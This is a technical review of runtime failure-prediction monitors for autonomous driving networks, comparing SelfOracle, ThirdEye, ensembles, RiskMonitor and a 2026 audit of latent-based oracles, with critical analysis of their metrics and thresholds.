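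SelfOracle averages the errors over the last $k$ frames and raises the alarm if the average reaches $\theta$, because one odd frame has little effect on the car. Suppose that $k$ is 10 and the errors are 0.038 in nine frames and 0.12 in one. The average is 0.046, which is below the threshold of 0.056, so there is no alarm. Averaging also delays the alarm. If the error jumps from 0.038 to 0.065 and stays there, the average takes seven frames to reach 0.056, or a little over half a second at the simulator's frame rate. Stocco and colleagues found that varying $k$ between 4 and 15 frames made little difference.

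### A rare error is not a likely crash

The 5% is a probability, but it is easy to mistake it for a different one. The threshold satisfies

$$P(e \geq \theta \mid \text{nominal driving}) = \varepsilon$$

which describes how unusual an error would be if nothing were wrong. A passenger would want to know $P(\text{failure} \mid e \geq \theta)$, the chance that the car will fail given that the alarm has gone off. Calculating that from the error would also require knowing how often failures happen and how often large errors come before them. Recordings of nominal driving contain no failures, so they can't supply either number.

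An error can be very rare in normal driving and still leave the probability of failure uncertain. Stocco and colleagues trained their driving networks until the networks could complete several sunny laps without failing, so almost every alarm in sunshine was false. When the researchers added bad weather and darkness but kept the same threshold, 28% of alarms came before a failure. The risk associated with an error of 0.06 therefore depends on the driving conditions. Even an error that only one nominal image in a thousand would exceed could come from an image of a car about to leave the road, or of a drivable road with an unusual billboard beside it.

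### The results on three tracks

Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle with three driving networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, which all steer from camera images. Each network drove on the three tracks of the Udacity simulator (Lake, Jungle and Mountain) under eight conditions. One condition matched the sunny weather in the training images, four each added one of a day-and-night cycle, rain, snow or fog, and three combined the day-and-night cycle with one kind of weather. This gave 72 simulations of two laps each, with no other vehicles on the tracks.

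One study compared five ways of reconstructing the image. The simple autoencoder has a single layer between input and output. Another version uses an LSTM, a network with a memory, to predict the current image from the previous ones. The variational autoencoder, which learns a probability distribution over codes, had the highest recall.

For comparison, Stocco and colleagues built an oracle from a method in *DeepRoad* (2018) for rejecting unsuitable images at runtime. The paper is mainly about testing driving networks before deployment, by generating the same road scene in different weather and checking whether a network's steering changes when it shouldn't. The oracle extracts features from each image with a network trained on ordinary photographs, reduces them to three numbers, and measures the distance to the nearest training images.

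The table gives the results for all three driving networks together, using the three-second windows described earlier. "Altered" means any condition other than sunshine.

| Oracle | Setting | Recall | False positive rate, altered | False positive rate, nominal | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 5% | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 28.3% |
| Variational autoencoder | 1% | 55.9% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 32.2% |
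| Simple autoencoder | 5% | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% | 29.8% |
| Simple autoencoder | 1% | 59.7% | 5.3% | 0.2% | 34.4% |
| LSTM | 5% | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% | 31.5% |
| DeepRoad | 5% | 32.7% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 12.1% |
| DeepRoad | 1% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 4.0% | 10.8% |

The figures are the same in the preprint and in the version that Stocco and colleagues published at ICSE 2020, a software engineering conference. The published version leaves out an incorrect sentence from the preprint's introduction, which paired the recall of 77% with a false alarm rate of 1% in nominal conditions. The table shows a rate of 4.6% at that setting. When the nominal rate was below 1%, recall was 56%.

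SelfOracle clearly did better than DeepRoad's method. At the 5% setting, it caught more than twice as many failures, with only slightly more false alarms, and it took about 3 milliseconds per image instead of 45. This is not a very demanding comparison, though. DeepRoad's designers built the method to reject unsuitable images, not to predict failures several seconds ahead. Stocco and colleagues also had to write their own version because no code was available, and it could only handle a sample of 3,000 training images. (The original used 600.)

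The simple autoencoder did about as well as the more sophisticated variational one. The LSTM had an AUROC of 0.915, almost the same as the variational autoencoder's 0.924, but its threshold was so high that it missed nine out of ten failures. A developer with only nominal data can't see this problem, because an oracle that never raises an alarm looks perfect on nominal drives.

Stocco and colleagues set the false alarm rate to 5% and measured a nominal rate of 4.6%, which they regard as evidence that the gamma curve is accurate. But the 5% applies to single images before smoothing, while the 4.6% applies to three-second windows after smoothing, with repeated false alarms left out. Averaging makes false alarms rarer, and giving the oracle 30 frames in which to raise one makes them more common, so the agreement may partly be luck. At the 1% setting, the measured rate was further off, at 0.2%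 for the variational autoencoder and 4.0% for DeepRoad's method. In practice, $\varepsilon$ adjusts the oracle's sensitivity, and a developer still has to measure the false alarm rate on separate drives.

The published abstract gives the main result as 77% of failures predicted up to six seconds in advance, which combines findings from two tests. The 77% comes from the test with a reaction period of a little over four seconds. The six seconds come from the test with longer reaction periods, for which Stocco and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve rather than recall. They write that this result "must be taken with care" because the weather gradually worsened. When Stocco and Tonella later tested the oracle in rain, its predictions were about equally good one to three seconds ahead and got worse beyond four.

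### Harmless novelty and familiar danger

SelfOracle makes mistakes wherever the set of familiar images differs from the set of inputs that a particular model handles acceptably, which Dario and colleagues call the "model scope". It raises a false alarm when the driving system handles an unfamiliar image acceptably, and it raises no alarm when the system fails on a familiar one.

In the table, the variational autoencoder's false positive rate at the 5% setting is more than twice as high in altered conditions as in sunshine. Stocco and colleagues explain that light rain or thin fog often changed the image without making the car fail. Neither the autoencoder nor the driving networks had seen such weather before, but the networks could often steer through it anyway.

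The differences between the driving networks are stronger evidence that SelfOracle responded to the weather and not to the driving network's confidence. Chauffeur was the most robust of the three, with 121 failures in the scored windows, compared with 196 for DAVE-2 and 209 for Epoch. An oracle that measured confidence should have raised fewer false alarms for Chauffeur, but SelfOracle raised 392, compared with 304 for DAVE-2 and 331 for Epoch. Its precision was 20% for Chauffeur, and about 33% for DAVE-2 and 32% for Epoch. The weather was the same for all three networks, so more of the alarms were false for Chauffeur because it failed less often.

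The experiment contained hardly any failures in familiar scenes, so it provides much less evidence about whether the oracle misses them. If a driving network has learned to take one bend badly on a clear day, the autoencoder has seen that bend many times and reconstructs it well, so it is unlikely to raise an alarm. A lane-keeping network on an empty track also can't hit a cyclist it failed to notice. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) later tested some failures in familiar scenes on the same simulator by planting faults in the driving network.

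SelfOracle can also miss a failure when the scene really is strange, if the autoencoder happens to copy it well. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that this can happen in the simplest kind of autoencoder, which uses only linear operations. Such an autoencoder learns a flat surface that runs as close as possible to the training data, and it copies each point by moving it to the nearest point on that surface. If the columns of a matrix $V$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the surface, the copy of $x$ is $x' = xVV^T$. Now take any point $a = cV^T$ on the surface, where $c$ is a list of coordinates. Since $V^TV$ is the identity matrix,

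$$a' = cV^TVV^T = cV^T = a$$

The copy has zero error, no matter how large $c$ is. The surface has no limit, but the training data cover only a small part of it.

Suppose two sensors always give equal readings between 0 and 1 in normal conditions. The autoencoder learns the line on which the readings are equal. The error is then zero if both sensors read 50, far outside the normal range, but greater than zero if they read 0.5 and 0.4, which may be harmless noise. The autoencoder has learned how the readings relate to each other, but not which values are normal.

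Real autoencoders are not linear, but many use units that behave linearly over wide ranges, and Bouman and Heskes found similar blind spots in them. They trained one on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, with a code of two numbers, and searched the possible codes for images that it copied with unusually little error. They found a shape that resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. An oracle built on this autoencoder would have rated the shape as more normal than every training image.

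Bouman and Heskes constructed these images, so the experiment doesn't show how often a road scene would fall into such a blind spot. They also found that the problem depended on the digits and on the random starting point of training. Some blind spots vanished after one round of training and came back after the next, which makes the problem hard to rule out. They recommend searching a trained autoencoder for blind spots before using it, which developers can do without recordings of failures. The search is easy when the code has two numbers, but harder when it is longer.

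Stocco and Tonella point out that a short code causes false alarms because the autoencoder copies some normal images badly, while a long code may cause missed failures because it lets the autoencoder copy abnormal images well.

### Retraining on false alarms

Developers can't foresee every harmless condition, so Stocco and Tonella proposed letting SelfOracle learn from its own false alarms through confidence-driven weighted retraining. Retraining the driving network on new images requires someone to supply the right steering angles, but SelfOracle's autoencoder needs no labels because its correct output is the input image itself. Every uneventful drive can therefore provide training data for the oracle, as long as it can identify which of its alarms were false.

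The method treats a frame as a likely false alarm if the reconstruction error was above the threshold but the car was driving well. Stocco and Tonella tried two measures of good driving. One was the distance from the centre of the road, with a limit of 1.5 metres on the Lake and Mountain tracks and 0.5 metres on the narrower Jungle track. The other was the uncertainty of the driving network, DAVE-2, which they measured by running it 128 times on the same image with random parts of the network switched off and seeing how much the steering angle varied. On sunny laps, the two measures correctly identified 91% and 92% of the false alarms.

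They had earlier tried to rebalance the training images by duplicating the likely false alarms and discarding many of the images that the autoencoder already copied well. This removed many false alarms, but the autoencoder partly forgot what it had known. On the Lake track, it began to raise false alarms on a long run of frames that it had previously copied well. The newer method keeps every image once and gives each one a weight $w_i$ in the quantity that training minimises:

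$$\mathcal{L}_w = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, d(x_i, x_i')$$

The weight is the image's reconstruction error, so an image with an error of 0.08 counts twice as much as one with an error of 0.04. Training therefore focuses on the images the autoencoder reconstructs poorly, without losing its ability to reconstruct the others. On average, the autoencoder forgot less than with the older method.

Stocco and Tonella tested this with DAVE-2 on the same three tracks. They retrained on sunny laps, then predicted failures in rain up to three seconds ahead. They used distance from the centre of the road to identify false alarms, and the table shows averages over the tracks. The "variational loss" is a training objective that also keeps similar images close together in the code.

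| Autoencoder | Likely false alarms in sunshine (frames), before → after | Recall in rain, before → after | Precision, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of 2 numbers, squared error | 156 → 60 | 66% → 72% | 60% → 85% |
| Code of 16 numbers, squared error | 154 → 8 | 88% → 95% | 70% → 81% |
| Code of 16 numbers, variational loss | 149 → 3 | 73% → 91% | 70% → 90% |

With the longer code, retraining removed nearly all the false alarms, and the oracle still caught the failures. The gains were smaller and less consistent with a two-number code like the original SelfOracle's. On the Jungle track, recall for the version trained on squared error fell from 36% to 28%.

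However, the reduction from 149 false alarms to 3 was measured with the threshold Stocco and Tonella had set before retraining. Their full method also sets a new threshold afterwards, at the error that 5% of nominal images exceed under the retrained autoencoder, so roughly 5% of nominal images would exceed the threshold again. The benefit of a better autoencoder would then have to be higher recall at the same false alarm rate.

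Recall rose even with the old threshold, which is a little surprising, because extra training on the images it reconstructed worst should make an autoencoder less likely to flag unusual ones. Stocco and Tonella attribute the improvement to a more accurate model of normal driving. Some of it may come from the additional training alone, which lasted up to 50 more rounds, since they didn't compare the result with an autoencoder that had the same extra training without the weights.

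The study also does little to test how the method handles harmless novelty. The false alarms the method removed came from sunny laps, where the autoencoder had trouble with rare stretches of a familiar track. Stocco and Tonella also counted false positives only on sunny drives, so an alarm in light rain that DAVE-2 handled safely did not lower the precision. They intend the method to cope with new conditions too, and it plausibly could. A proper test would retrain the oracle on harmless rain and then check whether it still predicts failures in dangerous rain.

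That test matters because retraining could make the oracle miss real danger. Suppose the car drives well through light snow for a week. The method classes the alarms as false, and the autoencoder learns to reconstruct snowy roads. When heavier snow comes, the reconstruction error is lower than it would have been before retraining, so the alarm may come later or not at all, although the driving network is no better at driving in snow. Stocco and Tonella warn that such coupling between driving system and oracle could have far-reaching consequences, though they did not see it in their experiments. Developers would have to check each retrained oracle against recordings of earlier failures before putting it back in the car.

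## Does it help to look inside the driving model?

SelfOracle shares only its training images with the driving network, so it can detect an unfamiliar scene but not a faulty network. Stocco and colleagues give an example in their 2022 paper on ThirdEye, an oracle that uses signals from inside the network. A deliberately damaged version of DAVE-2 was driving on a sunny track when it missed a right-hand bend and went straight off the road. The camera had shown an ordinary road until then, and SelfOracle's reconstruction error passed its threshold only once the car was off the track. ThirdEye's score had passed its threshold a few seconds earlier.

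In principle, an oracle that uses the driving network's own computations should detect such faults and raise fewer false alarms in unfamiliar conditions that the network can handle. Researchers have mainly tried attention maps, disagreement between versions of the network, and classifiers trained on latent representations.

### Attention maps

An attention map shows how strongly each pixel affects the network's output. If $f(x)$ is the steering angle for an image $x$, the map is the derivative

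$$h(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

ThirdEye's attention map gives a pixel a large value if a small change in that pixel would change the steering angle a lot. These values are derivatives, which can differ sharply between nearly identical images, so ThirdEye adds random noise to 20 copies of each image and averages the resulting maps. In normal driving, DAVE-2's attention is concentrated on the edges of the lane. Before a failure, some of it tends to move to the background.

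Stocco and colleagues tried three ways of turning a map into a risk score: its average value, the average change since the previous frame, and an autoencoder's error in reconstructing it. Their reasons for the two simpler scores are a little weak. They expected attention to become fainter and more scattered before a failure, which would lower the average, but their alarm goes off when the score is high. Their formula for the change between frames adds up increases and decreases over all pixels, so the score would be zero if attention moved from the road to the sky without changing in total.

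The evaluation of ThirdEye used 71 laps in the Udacity simulator. DAVE-2 drove 21 of them in severe weather or darkness and 30 in milder weather, and damaged versions of DAVE-2 drove the other 20 in sunshine. The damage imitated real training mistakes, such as wrong labels or a badly chosen learning rate. The cars left the road 349 times, and about two thirds of these failures came from the damaged versions. The oracles had to raise an alarm one, two or three seconds before each failure, and only alarms on sunny laps by the healthy DAVE-2 counted as false.

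With the score based on changes between frames, ThirdEye had a recall of 99% and a precision of 44%. SelfOracle had 86% and 31%. Stocco and colleagues combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ in the F3 score:

$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P + R}$$

This gives recall much more weight than precision. An oracle that catches every failure but raises four false alarms out of every five scores 71%, about the same as the 72% for one that raises no false alarms but misses 30% of failures.

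ThirdEye's average F3 score was 85%, compared with 57% for SelfOracle, but part of this gap looks doubtful. The paper reports an F3 score of 33% for SelfOracle in severe weather, but an average precision of 23% and recall of 87%, which would give an F3 score of 68%. Averaging over seven kinds of weather may explain some of the difference. If 68% is closer to the correct figure, SelfOracle's overall score would be about 69%, and ThirdEye's lead would shrink from 28 points to 16.

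The damaged networks matter more for the argument, and on those ThirdEye caught every failure, while SelfOracle caught 74%. But ThirdEye's threshold was set using sunny laps by the healthy DAVE-2. If a damaged network's attention maps always differ from the healthy network's, ThirdEye will raise alarms throughout the drive. Under the scoring rules, it would then get credit for predicting every failure, and none of the alarms in between would count as false. The perfect recall is therefore good evidence that ThirdEye can detect a damaged network, but weaker evidence that it can predict when that network is about to fail.

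### Disagreement between networks

A deep ensemble is a set of copies of one network, each trained from a different random starting point. The copies should give similar answers on familiar images because they all learned from the same examples, but they may disagree on unfamiliar ones.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from a single network, which processes each image many times with a different random set of units switched off each time. Developers normally use dropout only during training, to stop the network from fitting its examples too closely.

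Either way, the result is a set of steering angles $y_1, \dots, y_N$ for the same image. Their average $\bar{y}$ can serve as the steering command, and their variance as the risk score:

$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n \qquad\qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n - \bar{y})^2$$

Suppose five networks give steering angles of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 degrees. The average is 5 and the variance is 2/5, or 0.4. On another image they give −8, 2, 5, 9 and 17 degrees. The average is still 5, so the car would steer the same way, but the variance is 338/5, or 67.6. An oracle that received only the steering command could not tell these two images apart.

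The variance cannot reveal an error that all the networks share. If all five steer 5 degrees where the bend requires 15, the variance is zero.

### The 2024 comparison

Grewal and colleagues compared both methods with SelfOracle and ThirdEye on DAVE-2, a small lane-keeping network. They reused the ThirdEye study's recordings of more than 70 simulated laps, in which they counted 265 failures. For the ensembles, they trained 138 copies of DAVE-2 and combined them in groups of 2 to 120. For Monte Carlo dropout, they ran 2 to 128 passes and switched off 5% to 35% of the units, and 5% worked best.

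The table averages the results for alarms one, two and three seconds before a failure. Precision and recall cover all three groups of laps.

| Oracle | F3, severe weather | F3, milder weather | F3, damaged networks | Precision | Recall | F3, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 71% | 67% | 90% | 37% | 92% | 76% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87% | 89% | 93% | 78% | 94% | 90% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 87% | 93% | 95% | 79% | 96% | 92% |
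| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 90% | 93% | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| SelfOracle | 92% | 76% | 57% | 60% | 79% | 75% |
| ThirdEye | 66% | 47% | 84% | 24% | 88% | 66% |

The ensembles did best overall. Their advantage over SelfOracle was largest on the damaged networks, where SelfOracle's recall fell from 82% one second before a failure to 41% three seconds before. The recall of the ensemble of five fell only from 100% to 81%.

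The results are a little less impressive than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms", even with relatively few networks. But in severe weather, the ensembles of 5 and 10 networks had a precision of only 42%, and SelfOracle had a higher F3 score than either. Even the ensemble of 50 had a precision of 72% when predicting failures three seconds ahead in milder weather. False alarms were again counted only on sunny laps, so these figures exclude alarms in rain that the car handled safely.

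Grewal and colleagues also report each method at the threshold that gave it the best F3 score on the test failures. A developer couldn't choose a threshold this way before the failures happened. This probably matters less for the ensembles, which did well at every threshold tested.

ThirdEye outscored SelfOracle 85% to 57% in 2022, but SelfOracle led 75% to 66% when Grewal and colleagues compared them again. They attribute the changed scores to their new detection windows, which they based on each recording's actual frame rate instead of a fixed 15 frames. Because the scores depend so much on the windows, neither overall ranking is very secure. However, ThirdEye led by 27 percentage points on the damaged networks in both studies.

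Small ensembles were also fast. An ensemble of 5 took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle, 13.6 for dropout with 32 passes and 17.7 for an ensemble of 50. The original study measured 3 milliseconds for SelfOracle, so these figures depend heavily on the hardware and code. ThirdEye was 105 times slower than the ensembles. Even if that is relative to the ensemble of 5, it took about 260 milliseconds per image, too slow for a camera that delivers ten frames a second. The ensemble of 50 needed 1.37 GB of memory and ThirdEye 7.3 GB.

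It is less clear that the ensembles' scores came from inside the network that was driving. Grewal and colleagues had to retrain DAVE-2 to build the ensembles, and they kept only copies that could drive several laps in sunny conditions without a mistake. The failures came from existing recordings in which other networks, some of them damaged, drove the car. The researchers computed 15.7 million scores for 380,717 images, or about 41 per image, which fits with running many configurations over the same recordings.

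If so, the ensembles were made up of healthy networks scoring images from another network's drive, with no access to the damaged network's faults. They could still detect the car drifting into an odd position, because their predictions of how to steer back would differ. Such an ensemble is a useful oracle, but it assesses the driving network from the outside. ThirdEye computed its maps from the damaged networks, so its results are more direct evidence that looking inside helps, despite the problem with its threshold.

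### Reading a planner's latent representations

DAVE-2 drove on empty tracks. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, by Xiong and colleagues, describes RiskMonitor, an oracle for UniAD, the faster VAD and other planners that handle traffic.

These planners use one latent representation for the car's own plan and others for nearby road users. RiskMonitor is a small network that combines these representations, giving more weight to the road users that seem most relevant to the plan, and outputs a probability of collision. It does not change the planner. Xiong and colleagues trained RiskMonitor on nuScenes, a collection of recordings from real roads, by checking which plans would have brought the car within one metre of another road user in the next three seconds. About 8% of cases in the test recordings met this criterion.

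A second version also receives the planner's readable outputs, which are the positions it forecasts for each road user relative to the planned path. Xiong and colleagues compared both versions with the variance of the plan's endpoint and with a hand-written rule that applies the one-metre test to those forecasts.

| Oracle | AUROC, UniAD | AUROC, VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint variance, Monte Carlo dropout | 0.64 | not tested |
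| Endpoint variance, ensemble of 5 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Hand-written rule on the forecasts | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| RiskMonitor, latents only | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| RiskMonitor, latents and forecasts | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Disagreement between the networks worked well for lane keeping, but here it was not much better than guessing. This makes sense because the networks' plans often differ over a harmless choice, such as whether to pull away now or in a second. The networks can also agree on an unsafe plan if none of them has detected a pedestrian.

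The test was somewhat unfair to ensembles, however. Retraining a whole planner five times takes a lot of compute, so Xiong and colleagues retrained only its later stages. All five versions of UniAD shared the same detection modules, so a pedestrian missed by one would have been missed by all. The versions of VAD shared both their detection modules and their forecasts.

RiskMonitor's latents seem to contain some information that the planner's list of objects lacks. Between 11% and 21% of the collisions, depending on the planner, involved something the planner had not detected. The version that uses only latents still had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89 on these collisions. At a false positive rate of 10%, however, it caught a smaller share of them than of other collisions, so poor perception still makes the oracle worse.

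Adding the forecasts to the latents clearly helped. The experiment doesn't show whether adding the latents to the forecasts helped, because every learned version that received the forecasts also received latents. The only oracle that used a single planner's forecasts alone was a fixed rule or formula. A classifier trained on the same forecasts without the latents might have done nearly as well as the full RiskMonitor, or much worse.

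Even the full version is far from ready for use in a car. With one false alarm every two minutes, it detected 34% to 54% of the periods in which a planner was producing plans that would lead to a collision. The test recordings total only 50 minutes, which is too short to measure a false-alarm rate as low as one an hour.

### The 2026 audit

Advani and colleagues made the missing comparison in September 2026, testing whether latents improve an oracle that already has the information available outside the model. For VAD, this information was the state of the car, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path, 24 numbers in total. The latent representation of the plan has 512. They trained the same kind of small network on the 24 numbers, on the 512 and on all 536, and tested each network on nuScenes recordings not used in training.

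Their main definition of failure was a plan that averaged more than two metres from the human driver's path over the next three seconds. The table gives the AUROC for this and four other definitions.

| What counts as a failure | Latents only | State, command and plan | All three plus latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2 m from the human's path on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Over 1 m to the side after 3 seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
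| Heading more than 10° from the human's | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |
| Touching the road boundary when the human did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The 24 outside numbers (middle column) did better than the latents alone, which reached an AUROC of 0.868. Adding the latents to those numbers brought no statistically clear gain under any definition for which Advani and colleagues tested the combination. In most cases the score fell slightly, perhaps because 512 extra inputs gave a small network more chances to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

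Whether the latents beat the baseline depended on what the baseline included. When failure meant either a large deviation or a collision, the latents alone had an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.753 for the car's state and command and 0.815 for the planned path and command. A researcher who used either of these baselines would have concluded that looking inside helped. But a baseline that combined state, command and path had an AUROC of 0.900.

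### Is the comparison circular?

The outside baseline may have an unfair advantage. Three of the five definitions of failure measure the distance or angle between the planned path and the human's path, and the baseline receives the planned path as an input, though not the human's. At three seconds, 79% of the plans were more than a metre ahead of or behind the human driver, while only 31.5% were more than a metre to the side. Many "failures" were therefore differences in timing, which tend to be larger at higher speeds. A monitor could predict them from the speed and the planned path, without any information about the traffic.

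Advani and colleagues included the last two definitions in the table to address this. Clearance depends on where other road users actually went, and boundary contact depends on the map. The baseline receives neither, whereas VAD's latents could contain information about both. This should have given the latents an advantage, but they only matched the baseline on clearance and did worse on boundary contact.

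This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Both labels still depend on the planned path, so the baseline has half of the relevant geometry. The audit's main test was to combine the two oracles, but the clearance results only score them separately. Neither oracle predicted clearance well.

The clearance result also fits poorly with RiskMonitor's. On VAD and the same dataset, the version of RiskMonitor that used only latents detected plans that came within a metre of another road user with an AUROC of 0.85. Advani and colleagues got 0.705 from the latent representation of the plan, and 0.697 when they added the latents of 32 road users. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the labels differ in detail and about 13% of cases were failures in the audit, compared with about 8% for RiskMonitor. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the latents contain information about collisions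 that the audit's probes did not extract.

The audit's baseline also left out VAD's forecasts of other road users, which made it weaker than it could have been for this purpose. These forecasts are readable outputs too, and adding them raised RiskMonitor's AUROC to 0.91. The audit's evidence is therefore stronger for errors in the planned path than for collisions with other road users.

### Turning or failing?

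An oracle can score well in the audit without being able to recognise a bad plan. Plans often had the wrong heading in turns but rarely did on straight roads, so an oracle could get a high score just by recognising turns. Predicting heading errors from the driving command alone gave an AUROC of 0.795.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 moments are on straight roads, where 2% are failures, and the other 200 are in turns, where 40% are failures. An oracle that scores every turn 1 and every straight road 0 has an AUROC of 0.85, even though it cannot tell a good turn from a bad one and would raise an alarm at every turn.

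Advani and colleagues checked for this by looking at strongly curved paths separately. On those paths, all of their oracles, including those with latents, were close to chance at predicting heading errors. For sideways errors, the best AUROC was about 0.70, compared with 0.909 overall. The drop affects the latents and the outside baseline alike, and makes both much less useful than they appear from the overall scores.

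### The same test on a mapping network

The audit also covered LaneSegNet, a network that maps the lanes around the car from seven cameras. A frame counted as a failure if the predicted lanes were, on average, more than half a metre from the true ones. Predicting failures from the latents alone gave an AUROC of 0.780. Using a description of the predicted lanes instead, including their length, curvature, width and the network's confidence in them, gave 0.825, and using both gave 0.811.

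The 95% confidence interval for the change from adding latents ran from −0.035 to +0.008. When Advani and colleagues repeated the training five times, the average change was +0.006, with an interval from −0.016 to +0.027, so a gain of two or three hundredths is still possible. They also combined the two oracles' scores instead of their inputs. If the car discarded the riskiest 20% of frames, combining the scores lowered the share of failures among the rest only from 32.86% to 32.78%.

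The score excluded frames where no predicted lane matched a real one, and missed or invented lanes did not affect it in the other frames. The result therefore applies to lanes the network drew badly, but not to lanes it missed completely.

The audit also tested for unfamiliarity inside the models by measuring how unusual each latent representation was compared with the training data. This worked moderately well for LaneSegNet, with an AUROC of up to 0.729. For VAD, the AUROC was 0.500 for camera features and 0.526 for bird's-eye-view features, which is about as good as guessing, so moving SelfOracle's idea inside the planner would not have helped on these recordings.

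### Closed-loop tests

Advani and colleagues studied only two models and deliberately used simple classifiers. Their planning results are also open-loop, meaning that VAD's plans never moved the car, so nobody knows which plans would have led to a crash.

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, tested an oracle for latents on planners that were actually driving, in the CARLA simulator. They recorded collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route, and trained the oracle to predict them up to two seconds ahead. It gives each latent representation a score $\ell_n$ by multiplying its numbers by learned weights and adding them up. It then combines the $N$ scores as

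$$g = \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{\ell_n}\right)$$

This keeps the low scores of many harmless road users from diluting the high score of a dangerous one. If nine representations score 0 and one scores 5, the ordinary average is 0.5, but $g$ is 2.8.

With latents, the AUROC was 0.868 for UniAD, 0.853 for VAD and 0.833 for DriveTransformer, another end-to-end planner. The best oracle without latents measured how much the recent plans and controls had been changing, and its AUROCs were 0.751, 0.810 and 0.715, in the same order. A trained version of that oracle improved to 0.791 on DriveTransformer, still below the result with latents.

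Results per event were more mixed. Liang and colleagues set each threshold on separate routes and kept it fixed for the test, which gave false positive rates of 4% to 6%. For UniAD, the oracle based on latents warned of 76% of the events, compared with 56% for the simpler oracle based on changing plans. For VAD, the figures were 81% and 70%. For DriveTransformer, however, the latent-based oracle warned of only 44%, compared with 60% for the plan-based one.

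This result looks more favorable to latents than the audit's, but its baseline measured how much the plans and controls changed, whereas the audit's baseline included the plan itself and the car's state. Liang and colleagues did not test whether latents improve a strong baseline like the audit's, and they warn that their comparisons don't establish whether internal or output signals are better in general.

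Speed is a clearer advantage. For UniAD, the oracle added 1.9 milliseconds per step, or 0.2% of the planner's running time. This implies that UniAD itself takes nearly a second per step on the chip used, so running an ensemble of complete UniADs would take a lot of computation.

Latents also can't supply information that the planner never computed. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained simple classifiers to read forecasts of other vehicles' movements from inside driving models. They found that models with good closed-loop scores often failed to form these forecasts in time when a collision was close. An oracle that depends on the same forecasts may therefore also be late when a collision is close.

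### Images, outputs and latents

The lane-keeping studies and the audit can both be right, because they compared the driving model's internal signals with different alternatives. The lane-keeping studies compared them with the camera image, which shows little about a faulty network until the car is out of position. The audit compared them with the planner's output and the car's motion. A faulty network will often produce a strange plan, which an oracle can detect without access to the latents.

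There is good reason to give an oracle more than images, but much less reason to think the extra information has to come from inside the driving model. The lane-keeping studies don't settle this for DAVE-2 because they did not test a simpler alternative, a classifier that reads DAVE-2's recent steering angles together with the car's speed and position in the lane. Such a classifier might have detected the damaged networks just as early.

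For a planner such as VAD, it makes sense to predict failures from the car's state, the planned path and the forecasts for other road users first, and to add latents only if they catch more failures at the same false alarm rate. Latents seem most likely to help with collisions involving objects that the planner failed to detect. The forecasts leave out those objects, but RiskMonitor's results suggest that the latents sometimes contain information about them.

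## What does an oracle gain from training on collisions?

The oracles that did best with planners such as UniAD and VAD had all learned from examples of failure, whereas SelfOracle learns only from normal driving. An oracle trained on collisions learns from recorded moments labeled by whether a collision followed within the next few seconds. Its score therefore reflects the risk of failure rather than how unusual the image is.

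### From unusual to dangerous

Training usually minimises the binary cross-entropy. For a moment with risk score $s$ and label $y$, which is 1 if a collision followed and 0 if not, this is

$$\ell(s, y) = -y\ln s - (1-y)\ln(1-s)$$

When a collision follows, the loss is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 2.30 for a score of 0.1, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. If the oracle can't distinguish between 100 training moments, 30 of which came before a collision, the average loss is lowest when it gives all of them a score of 0.3.

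Training on collisions lets an oracle's score estimate the probability of failure given the current signals. SelfOracle's recordings of normal driving could not provide this estimate. The estimate holds only for the mix of safe and pre-collision moments in the training data. In one of EvoEye's simulated training sets, 12% of frames came before a collision. If the same kinds of moments occurred on a real road, but only one frame in 10,000 came before a collision, a score of 0.3 would correspond to a probability of about 0.03%. The scores would still rank the moments correctly, but they would be far too high to use as probabilities.

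To measure what failure labels add, researchers have to compare two oracles with the same inputs, only one of which was trained on those labels. Advani and colleagues did this for LaneSegNet, the lane-mapping network. Scoring its bird's-eye-view features by how unusual they were gave an AUROC of 0.729, while a classifier trained on the same features to recognise badly drawn lanes reached 0.773. With features from the camera images, training raised the AUROC from 0.679 to 0.753.

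Liang and colleagues report a larger gain for the oracle that measures how much DriveTransformer's plans and controls have been changing. Training a classifier version of it on recorded failures raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.127 to 0.231. On VAD, the unfamiliarity oracle did no better than guessing, while a classifier trained on the planning latents reached an AUROC of 0.844. That gap looks larger still, but the two oracles used different features, so the labels may explain only part of it.

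### Where the failures come from

The drawback of this approach is that someone has to produce the failures before the oracle can train on them. A car that crashed once every 830 hours would have to drive for more than 27,000 hours to produce 33 collisions, the number in EvoEye's motorway training set.

In *Deep Predictive Models for Collision Risk Assessment in Autonomous Driving*, Strickland, Fainekos and Ben Amor (2017) suggested using airbag activations as labels. No such recordings were available, so they simulated two cars approaching an intersection. In two of their four scenarios, the delay before the monitored car set off determined whether the cars collided, and the simulator supplied the label automatically.

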